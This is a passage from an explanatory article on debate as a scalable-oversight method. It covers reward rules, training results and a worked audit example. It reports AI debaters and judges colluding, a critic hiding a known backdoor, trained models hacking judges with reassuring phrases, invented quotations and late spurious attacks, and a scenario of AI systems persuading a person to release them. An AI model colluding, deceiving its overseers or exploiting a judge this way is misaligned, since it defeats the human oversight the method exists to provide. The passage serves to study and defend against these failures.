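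A developer who wants short debates can set the same hard limit for both sides, which leaves the total reward unchanged. Another option is to take some reward from the debater that writes more and give it to its opponent. In the example with token charges, a lone attacker would still get 0.7, but the other debater would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. If both attacked or both went easy, each would get 0.5. Attacking is again better whatever the other does, and a pact to go easy gains nothing. But each debater now gains when the other writes at length, so it may try to provoke long replies. The hard limit therefore seems better, provided it leaves enough room to explain a flaw.

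If the judge marks each debater out of ten and each debater's reward is its own mark, both gain from anything that makes the judge more generous, such as flattery. This shared incentive is also easy to remove, by subtracting the opponent's mark from each debater's reward. A debater can still gain by flattering the judge into favouring it over its opponent, as it can under every rule in the table.

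### Letting the critic agree

A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer has a reason to attack sound answers. Rewarding the critic for endorsing accepted answers too is meant to correct this, but can do more harm than the original problem, because the critic may then gain by endorsing answers it knows are wrong. Suppose the proposer's program is wrong, and the judge upholds 80 per cent of valid objections but accepts 90 per cent of wrong programs that both debaters endorse. If the critic earns 1 for either a successful objection or an accepted endorsement, it averages 0.8 by objecting and 0.9 by endorsing.

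Elasky and colleagues, whose experiments let the critic agree, have proposed a mixed-sum rule for training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree they get nothing, except that both lose if both are wrong. Take the gains and losses to be 1 and −1, and let the judge decide who is wrong. With the same wrong program, the critic's averages are

objecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

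endorsing: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

so it now does much better by objecting. It should do so whenever its chance of persuading the judge is more than half the chance that the judge would accept the program with both debaters behind it. If the program is sound, the judge upholds 20 per cent of invalid objections and accepts 95 per cent of endorsed programs, objecting averages −0.6 and endorsing −0.05. The critic's interest is to tell the truth in both cases.

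The mixed-sum rule also gives the debaters little reason to collude. Their combined reward is zero when they disagree, zero when they agree and the judge accepts, and −2 when they agree and the judge rejects. They therefore can't earn more in total by agreeing on a wrong answer than by arguing about it openly, which makes this rule clearly better than one that lets both win.

Under this reward scheme, the proposer does best by writing correct programs that look wrong, because it gets nothing for a sound program that the critic endorses but gains 1 if the critic attacks the program and loses. This is a bad habit to teach a model whose work people have to check. A small reward for accepted answers might discourage it, but would give the debaters more to gain from agreeing.

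Someone also has to establish that both debaters are wrong. A developer training on problems with known answers can check those answers. On the problems debate is meant for, only the judge can do it, and two debaters who agree give the judge little reason to look harder. Until someone trains models under both this rule and a zero-sum one, the choice between them depends largely on the judge. If the judge reliably dismisses bad objections, the zero-sum rule has little downside, and the debaters can't both raise their scores by colluding.

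### Judges with something to gain

Setting debaters against each other is useful only while the verdict depends on who is right. The judge in the DeepMind runs stays fixed, so no reward shapes its verdicts. A judge that learns alongside the debaters also needs a reward, and a suitable one is hard to find.

Rewarding correct verdicts requires knowing the answers. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Irving, Christiano and Amodei trained the judge beforehand and then kept it fixed. They thought training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test, because it would assume access to the truth, which debate is supposed to work without.

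Developers may be tempted to reward judges for agreeing with each other instead, because they can measure agreement without knowing any answers. Suppose two judges judge the same debate, and each earns 1 if their verdicts match. Each can read carefully and be right 90 per cent of the time, or pick the first speaker, who is right half the time. If both read carefully and err independently, their verdicts match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

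| | Second judge reads carefully | Second judge picks the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First judge reads carefully | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| First judge picks the first speaker | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Either judge would get less reward if it alone stopped reading, but both would get more if both stopped. If training reached this arrangement, the rewards would give neither judge an incentive to change. The debaters' rewards would still add up to 1, and each debater would still be rewarded for winning, but nothing they said would affect the outcome.

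Rewarding the judge for agreeing with the debaters is worse. If the critic is also rewarded when an answer is accepted, all three parties get their highest reward when the critic endorses everything and the judge approves. If a judge needs more training, it seems safer to train it between debate runs, on questions that people have checked, and then hold it fixed again. Neither precaution removes a goal that the judge already shares with the debaters, which is a particular worry when all three come from one model family.

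### If all three want something else

Some sceptics doubt that any reward inside the debate could keep very capable systems opposed. One objection to Buhl and colleagues' safety case compares debate to a dictatorship in which two prisoners are made to argue in front of a third. All three care more about escaping than about the debate, so the debaters may cooperate, the judge may misreport the result, or all three may work together against the dictator. In another version, the debaters and the judge together persuade a person to release them.

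The 2018 paper considers a related case, in which Alice hacks the software that runs the debate so that both debaters win for ever. It answers that Bob can win by reporting her. That incentive is weak here, because Bob would give up endless wins for one. Irving and his co-authors were uneasy too. They note that debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also safer if it can correct a sudden large defection, but that a system relying only on the debaters' good behaviour probably wouldn't survive a large disturbance.

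The reply from the safety case's side relies on exploration guarantees, its term for evidence that training has tried the strategies that matter. If Bob deliberately ignores a flaw, he passes up a higher reward. In the backdoor example, he gets 0.1 from the judge when he could have had 0.9. If a developer could show that no untried strategy would earn the debaters much more, that would be evidence against this sort of collusion. Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee, a gap acknowledged in the reply. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have studied small models that they set up to hold back on certain topics during debate training, and their early results suggest that debate may be slow to train this behaviour away.

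The reply to collusion that includes the judge is that the same method might work in principle, and that a much weaker judge may be unable to hold back strategically. The first claim seems doubtful if the method checks only the debaters. A judge colluding to keep the backdoor in use can reject Bob's report and give him a reward of 0.1 whether or not he speaks. A search for better strategies would then find none, so the debaters would appear to be doing their best. Because the guarantee about the debaters depends on the judge's rewards, the developer needs separate evidence about the judge.

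Defenders of the safety case also concede that their account of keeping the surrounding system secure is the weakest part of the argument. They expect a period in which other safeguards can contain the models while debate catches subtler sabotage of research. That period would be short if AI systems went quickly from useful to vastly superhuman, so the argument will not reassure people who expect such fast progress.

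### Similar or different debaters

Eric Drexler is more optimistic about preventing collusion. He argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that deceptive collusion requires coordination, which becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. Developers control all of these. They can put several dissimilar systems to work on the same problem, keep them from communicating, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work.

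Having more critics helps only to the extent that they decide independently. Suppose a critic that notices a backdoor stays silent 80 per cent of the time. If five critics notice it and decide independently, all five stay silent only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Five copies that always decide alike stay silent 80 per cent of the time, the same as one. Debate between two copies of one model is therefore close to the worst arrangement by Drexler's criteria. His remedy needs critics with different goals, not just different developers, and researchers know much less about how models' goals correlate than about how their errors do.

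Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superhuman AI, rejects this approach for sufficiently intelligent systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if their goals differ. For instance, a system that designs a machine could build in a way to share the gains that the system checking the design would recognise but people would not. The checker would then have a reason to approve the design. Drexler's argument is stronger for current models, which would have trouble verifying such a bargain, than for the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

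In a debate with Irving on scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superhuman systems, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed. How much protection the debaters' rewards must provide depends partly on who is right, because debaters are less likely to share a dangerous goal if other alignment methods mostly work.

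Irving has argued in comments on an online forum that debaters should be similar, as the 2018 paper did. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's advice. Irving thinks that if Alice and Bob are similar, letting Bob see either Alice's thoughts or the context she works from is enough to keep her from hiding things.

Irving and Drexler address different failures. A copy with access to Alice's reasoning is well placed to detect a backdoor, but may share Alice's reasons for hiding it. A different model may not share those reasons, but it may also never find the backdoor. A developer could use a copy as the regular opponent and have a different model review a sample of the same answers. When the different model finds a flaw that the copy didn't mention, the developer can look in the copy's private reasoning for evidence of whether it missed the flaw or hid it.

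## Training debaters against a judge

A reward rule affects debaters only through training, in which the model plays the game repeatedly and is adjusted after each batch. The theorems about debate don't establish that training will produce debaters who play well, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore centre on learning. Few experiments have trained debaters, and the two largest recent ones had conflicting results on whether the judge remains reliable as the debaters train against it.

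### The training loop

One model plays both debaters, with a different prompt for each role. In the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a training step works like this:

1. The software picks a problem and, at random, one turn of the debate to train, such as Bob's critique.
2. The model writes the earlier turns once, and these stay fixed.
3. The model writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each version to its end.
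4. The judge reads each finished debate and votes eight times.
5. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the versions that scored well and less likely to write those that scored badly.

Because the earlier turns stay fixed, all the critiques in a group attack the same solution, and their scores are comparable. DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but a common one, GRPO, gives version i the weight

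Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average and s is the group's standard deviation. If four critiques earn Bob 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, training encourages the first, discourages the last and ignores the other two. Only differences within the group count. Updates from both roles change the same weights, while the judge never changes.

After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's first answers become correct. They compare him to a lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

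### How training finds the judge's weaknesses

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of ordinary wrong ones, but 95 per cent of wrong answers that contain a certain reassuring phrase. On a problem the model can't solve, the phrase raises its average reward from 0.3 to 0.95. Even on a problem it can solve, a plain right answer earns less on average than a wrong one with the phrase. If the model writes the phrase by chance, training will make the phrase more common, without any planning by the model.

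The phrase also works on every problem, whereas each new problem needs its own mathematics. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their data. The model did much better on the training problems than on new ones when it was rewarded for correct answers. The difference was smaller when it was rewarded for winning the judge's votes, so whatever won votes on the training problems tended to win them on new problems too.

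An opponent can discourage use of the phrase by exposing it. Suppose Bob does this in 80 per cent of debates, and the judge then accepts only 10 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 95 per cent when he doesn't. A debater who uses the phrase to defend a wrong answer then gets an average reward of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27, far less than for a right answer. But Bob is learning from the same judge, and he may find phrases that make it reject right answers.

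Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model strongly optimised against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. In all their experiments, a model that trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it.

### An earlier success with a hidden story

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first clear success in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended assigned answers to questions about a story, and the judge saw only their arguments and quotes. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with a consultant 72 per cent of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit.

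At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers played the debate on from each to estimate how confident the judge would end up in that side. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's confidence after each speech. With confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, P is 0.80. With 0.52 and 0.5 it is only 0.53, so the model learns little from differences that may be noise.

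The trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 per cent before this training. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 questions. Training consultants also made them more persuasive, raising their success rate from 36 to about 50 per cent, but did not make judges more accurate.

The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Their new skills also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained against. Debaters' win rates under the training judge and under an ordinary GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen et al. conclude that the debaters had learned something more generally useful than the consultants, who had learned what impressed one particular judge. However, both judges were OpenAI models, so skills that exploited a weakness common to that family would have carried over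 too.

Letting the debaters reply to each other again made little difference to the judges' accuracy. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after double consultancies, where neither side sees the other's case. Having an opponent may have mattered more during training, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one. The experiment also suited debate, since the judge mainly lacked facts and the debaters learned to supply them. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

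### Google DeepMind's comparison

Kenton and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics problems whose final answers they could check. The debaters came from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the baseline, RLAIF, Alice had no opponent and her reward came directly from the judge's votes. The other kind rewarded her for matching the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge-based method could achieve.

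Under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. Her solutions began to include passages that impersonated the judge or Bob, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem from late in training, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Alice had to count the possible typing orders after lunch, knowing only that the secretary had typed letter 8 before lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. Alice assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch and answered 128, and the judge agreed.

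Accuracy rose and then levelled off under debate. In one debate, Alice gave a minimum for an expression that it can't reach. Bob pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against her.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (RLAIF) | 72.63% |
| Judge reads the solution and critique (debate) | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

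Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key. In absolute terms this is about two percentage points, and the percentage is quite uncertain. At the lower end of the reported confidence interval, debate's peak is 73.69 per cent. With the other two figures unchanged, the share recovered would be 23 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the analysis treated several answers to the same problem as independent. It also pooled four debate runs and three RLAIF runs, but had only one run with the answer key.

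The more useful result is that debate stayed near its peak. Finding the peak requires correct answers, which a developer who has to rely on a judge won't have. With RLAIF, such a developer could easily train for too long and end up with a much worse model.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes could delay judge hacking without help from Bob. The higher peak suggests Bob did help, but the fairest baseline would be RLAIF at the same slow rate.

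Win rates can stay steady while both debaters improve equally fast, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40 per cent of training and Bob for roughly the first 25 per cent. Neither appeared to abandon old tactics and later return to them.

### Measuring judge hacking

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the **Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

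MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

The table uses invented figures for 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
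|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Alice exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Bob exploits the judge | 30 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Anyone watching only Alice's reward would take the second row for a success. MCC falls whichever debater exploits the judge.

The MCC fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate. It can also fall without reward hacking, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Accuracy that falls while reward rises is a clearer sign of hacking, and this also happened in the RLAIF runs.

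### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The model exploited this judge faster under RLAIF. One critique from Bob helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique.

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help, because a single critique was enough to keep the judge's performance stable. The handicapped judge left more room for improvement, and Bob learned to bluff it. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal lets Alice correct such claims, but she also learned to use it for rhetoric, with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics,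 which Kenton and colleagues treat as tentative evidence that extra turns are useful.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another experiment, Alice's prompt told her to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower, but training with either debate or RLAIF raised it to roughly the usual peak. The researchers think that ignoring the prompt and solving the problem was the easier way to win. Under RLAIF, Alice then exploited the judge as before.

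They also told Bob to steer the handicapped judge towards the wrong verdict. Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob continued to invent mistakes, and the judge performed worse than when Bob had ordinary instructions. Bob is also rewarded for misleading the judge when Alice is right, so training did not discourage him from doing it.

These results show that rewards can override a prompt. A goal that a model acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove. The prompted Alice was an easy case, and she sometimes wrote in her solution that she was supposed to give a wrong answer.

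### The critic's advantage and word limits

Alice has to write a solution that will withstand any criticism, while Bob can tailor his critique to what she wrote. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer. The judge favoured long critiques, so Bob won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Alice loses whatever she writes, her right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so she can't learn from it.

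Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Bob could still reason privately at any length, but he lost reward in proportion to the number of words he wrote over the limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Because the penalty applies only above the limit, it gives the debaters little reason to hold back against each other.

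A short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless some rule restrains the players. Asking Bob to be honest didn't restrain him. He learned the same habits whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution. He conceded often early in training but rarely by the end.

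Another experiment tested whether Bob was unable to criticise well. When Alice was frozen and Bob's reward came from the answer key, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When his reward instead depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. If so, a more responsive judge would help more than a more knowledgeable critic.

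### One family in every role

Alice, Bob and the judge were all Gemini models. Kenton and colleagues caution that the judge and debaters shared similar architectures and training distributions, so the results may not carry over to people overseeing superhuman systems. They add that this setup may still be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

The shared model family could have affected the comparison in both directions. Shared misconceptions would make debate look less useful than it could be with more varied models, while a preference for Gemini's style would distort RLAIF more than debate. Repeating the experiment with a judge from another developer would show which effect is larger.

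### When the critic wins with bad criticism

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment with Qwen debaters. In that experiment, the proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism. With a Llama judge, debate produced more accurate answers than consultancy but less accurate answers than training on the answer key. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods performed about equally well.

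Meanwhile, the judges rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In four-turn debates, it first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but later.

Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training compares answers with each other. If the judge comes to accept only 10 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, a right answer still receives five times as much reward as a wrong one on average. The training signal vanishes only if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

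| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' model |
| Problems | Competition mathematics with room to improve | An easier set that the debaters had largely mastered |
| Private reasoning | Any length | At most 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal | Critic |
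| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words |
| Effect on the judge | Stable for much longer than under RLAIF | Rejects more and more right answers |

The length limit most likely explains the difference, because DeepMind's critic also dominated when its length wasn't limited. Speaking last made the late attack possible, and that tactic would fail if the proposer could answer it. But speaking last can't be the whole cause, since DeepMind's critic usually spoke last too.

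Easy problems probably made matters worse. If 90 per cent of the proposer's answers are right, the critic can win at most 10 per cent of its debates without misleading the judge. If 70 per cent are right, it can honestly win up to 30 per cent. Harder problems therefore give the critic more practice at finding real mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues think the other team needed the 768-token cap on private reasoning to make the problems hard enough for its model. If so, part of the improvement in answers may have come from the model learning to reason within that limit.

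Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, and neither team varied these factors one at a time. Two possible remedies for spurious criticism are penalising the critic when the proposer exposes it and having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites both studies and describes stopping debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

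### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs at DeepMind, training Alice with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Alice and the critic have to train together. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result, using a substitute for training that needs less compute.

In **best-of-n sampling**, the model writes n answers and submits the one that the judge scores highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They could then calculate the effect of any n without generating more text. If k is an answer's rank from the bottom among N answers, best-of-n chooses it with probability

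(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite answer has an 18 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 2 per cent in a random draw.

When the judge read coding solutions without a critique, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and visual puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in the formal language Lean. Extra thinking tokens for the proposer did not explain the gains on code and puzzles. Selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference overall.

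This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind result. In training, Alice has many steps to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas with best-of-n she gets only a few attempts at each problem and can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to detect small benefits from a better critic. A follow-up comment on the study reports that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique rarely did. Averaging would be simple to try in training.

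One of the study's examples also shows that selecting for effective critiques can reward a critique that contains an error. The problem asks how many moves a random walk needs on average to visit every node of a tree. For a centre with two leaves, the proposer's formula gives 6. The calculation in a weak critique also gave 6, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach the first leaf and an average of four more to reach the other. Although the formula does fail, as the stronger critique claimed, training on that verdict would reward the critic for a confident calculation that nobody had checked.

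### The judge's ability or its distance from the debaters

DeepMind's handicapped judge was easier to exploit, but handicapping a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the debaters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tried to separate these two effects by training two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics against a range of fixed judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The training included no critic, so the study examines the hacking that debate is supposed to prevent rather than debate itself.

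Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts at the start and f is the share it accepts later, then the extent of the hacking is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

The share of the smaller model's wrong answers that one judge with 7 billion parameters accepted rose from 16 to 47 per cent, so h was about 0.37. For a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the share rose from 45 to 99 per cent, so h was 0.98.

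Judges with a higher AUC before training ended up less deceived (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The results on speed also suggest that the size gap between model and judge isn't decisive. The smaller model deceived its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model did, even though its judge was about six times its size and the larger model's judge was only about five times its size.

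With 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. In 11 of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger model. Still, it seems more sensible to choose a judge by its accuracy on the task than by its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h against the smaller model was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The Qwen judge, from the same family as the model in training, was the hardest to deceive. It also had the highest AUC at the start, which may matter more than its family.

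### Restraining the model without an opponent

Developers can also slow judge hacking by limiting how training changes the model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained against a small Qwen judge quickly learned to get high scores with stray brackets and formatting tags, even though the judge could see the correct answer. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented the worst of this hacking. Gradients had grown when the hacking began, and a penalty on large gradients also prevented the worst of it, with better final accuracy. With the gradient penalty, training against a weaker judge worked as well as training against a stronger judge without it. The gradient penalty can backfire if the judge has a flaw that the model can exploit without large gradients.

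These penalties need no critic and no second set of prompts, so they are a natural alternative to debate. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better as models improve, because a stronger model is also a stronger critic. Testing this would require training the same model against the same judge with each method separately and then with both together.

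## Auditing a debate system before relying on it

A developer can't determine from published results whether debate will work in a particular system. In the experiments so far, changing a prompt, a word limit or a judge sometimes removed the benefit of debate. The developer therefore has to test their own system, and test it again as training changes the debaters.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer managers' questions by writing database queries. A proposer writes each query, a critic (a copy of the same model) looks for mistakes, and a smaller model from the same family decides whether to accept the query. If a manager asks how many customers renewed in March, a query that counts contracts will count anyone with two contracts twice. The company and its numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

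### Questions with known answers

The company first needs questions whose answers it has and the judge doesn't. Questions that its analysts answered by hand and never published are ideal. Public benchmarks are riskier because their answers may have been in the judge's training data. The judge would then do better without debate than it would on new work, which would hide any benefit from debate. Zhou reduced this risk in one experiment by using only the 120 most recent problems of a suitable type from a public collection of coding tasks.

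The proposer answers the questions, and the company keeps 200 of its right queries and 200 of its wrong ones. The wrong queries are the proposer's own mistakes, so they resemble the ones the judge will face in use. An analyst should recheck any label that a debate contradicts, in case the label is wrong. The analyst should also recheck a random sample of the other labels, because correcting only the contradicted ones would bias the results in favour of debate.

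Before paying for full debates, the company can have the critic and the judge each mark the 400 queries separately. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate probably won't help.

### Three formats on the same 400 queries

The judge then assesses every query three times in separate sessions: alone, after a consultancy and after a debate.

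| Format | Wrong queries accepted, of 200 | Right queries rejected, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 40 | 75% |
| Consultancy | 76 | 30 | 73.5% |
| Debate | 36 | 44 | 80% |

Compared with the judge alone, debate corrected 40 verdicts and spoiled 20, for a net gain of 20 out of 400, or 5 percentage points. The 340 verdicts that stayed the same don't favour either format, so the usual test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the 60 that changed:

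z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.58

If debate made no difference, corrections and spoiled verdicts would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test and recommends the mid-p version, which also gives about 0.01 here. The traditional exact version is too cautious and gives 0.013. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 9 points, so debate probably helps, but perhaps not by much.

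Using the same queries in every format makes the test more sensitive. If the company had compared 75 per cent on one set of 400 queries with 80 per cent on another, the p-value would have been about 0.09. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences for this reason and gives a formula for choosing the number of questions in advance. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does similar calculations. If debate truly gains 5 points and changes 15 per cent of verdicts, 400 queries give about a 73 per cent chance of detecting the gain. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gain would take about 2,900 queries.

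Testing many formats increases the risk of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5 per cent level found at least one false difference in 19 per cent of simulations. Multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4 per cent. The company's three formats give three comparisons, and its corrected p-value is about 0.03.

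Many of the 400 queries may also use the same few database tables, so one misunderstanding about a table could make many verdicts wrong. In simulations with grouped questions, Mandujano Reyes found that ignoring the groups understated the uncertainty of a model's score by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. If the uncertainty of the company's gain were 1.4 times as large, the uncorrected p-value would rise above 0.05. Running each debate five times wouldn't solve this, because the company would still have only 400 queries.

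An audit should count wrong queries accepted and right queries rejected separately, because half of the test queries are wrong and far fewer may be wrong in use. If only one in ten were wrong, then for every 1,000 queries, debate would stop 12 more wrong ones than the judge alone but also reject 18 more right ones. Overall accuracy would fall from 79 to 78 per cent, even though the share of accepted queries that are wrong would drop from 4 to 2.5 per cent. Debate is still worthwhile if acting on a wrong figure is much worse than having to recheck a sound query.

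### Crossing two model families

The debaters and the judge come from the same family, A. To test whether this makes the judge too lenient, the company adds debaters and a judge from another family, B. It collects 200 wrong queries from each family's proposer and has both judges read every debate about them. The table shows the share of wrong queries that each judge accepted.

| | Judge from A | Judge from B |
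|---|---|---|
| Debaters from A | 18% | 11% |
| Debaters from B | 12% | 17% |

Judges accepted an average of 17.5 per cent of wrong queries from their own family and 11.5 per cent from the other, a difference of 6 percentage points. Switching the whole system to family B would not have revealed this difference, because the rate would have fallen only from 18 to 17 per cent.

The crossed design cancels out differences in the judges' general leniency. If the judge from A accepted 5 points more of everybody's wrong queries, the 18 and the 12 would both rise by 5, and the difference between the averages would still be 6. Differences in the debaters' persuasiveness cancel in the same way. The correction for family preference uses the same idea when it compares different judges on the same candidate.

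The paired test works here too, because both judges read the same transcripts. Suppose they disagreed about 68 of the 400 debates, and in 46 of those the judge from the debaters' own family accepted the wrong query. Then p is about 0.004, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 10 points.

The design can't distinguish shared errors from family preference. Using only questions that both judges answer correctly on their own would remove most of the shared errors. The company could also have a model from a third family reword the transcripts. If the difference shrinks, the wording probably mattered, although rewording can also damage a good argument.

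The design also can't show whether the critic misses the proposer's mistakes, because the two models always come from the same family. To test this, the company would have to pair proposers from A with critics from B, and vice versa. Two families are too few to support a general conclusion about families, and they may be less independent than they look if one was trained on the other's text.

Before switching to the judge from B, the company should check how many correct queries that judge rejects. A judge that tends to reject unfamiliar text will accept fewer wrong queries from another family, but it may also reject more correct ones.

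### What a panel of judges is worth

The company might consider having five judges vote instead. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. To measure this, the company can score every verdict on the labelled queries as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculate the correlation for each pair of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth about

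n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7. However many judges the company adds at that correlation, the panel will never be worth more than two.

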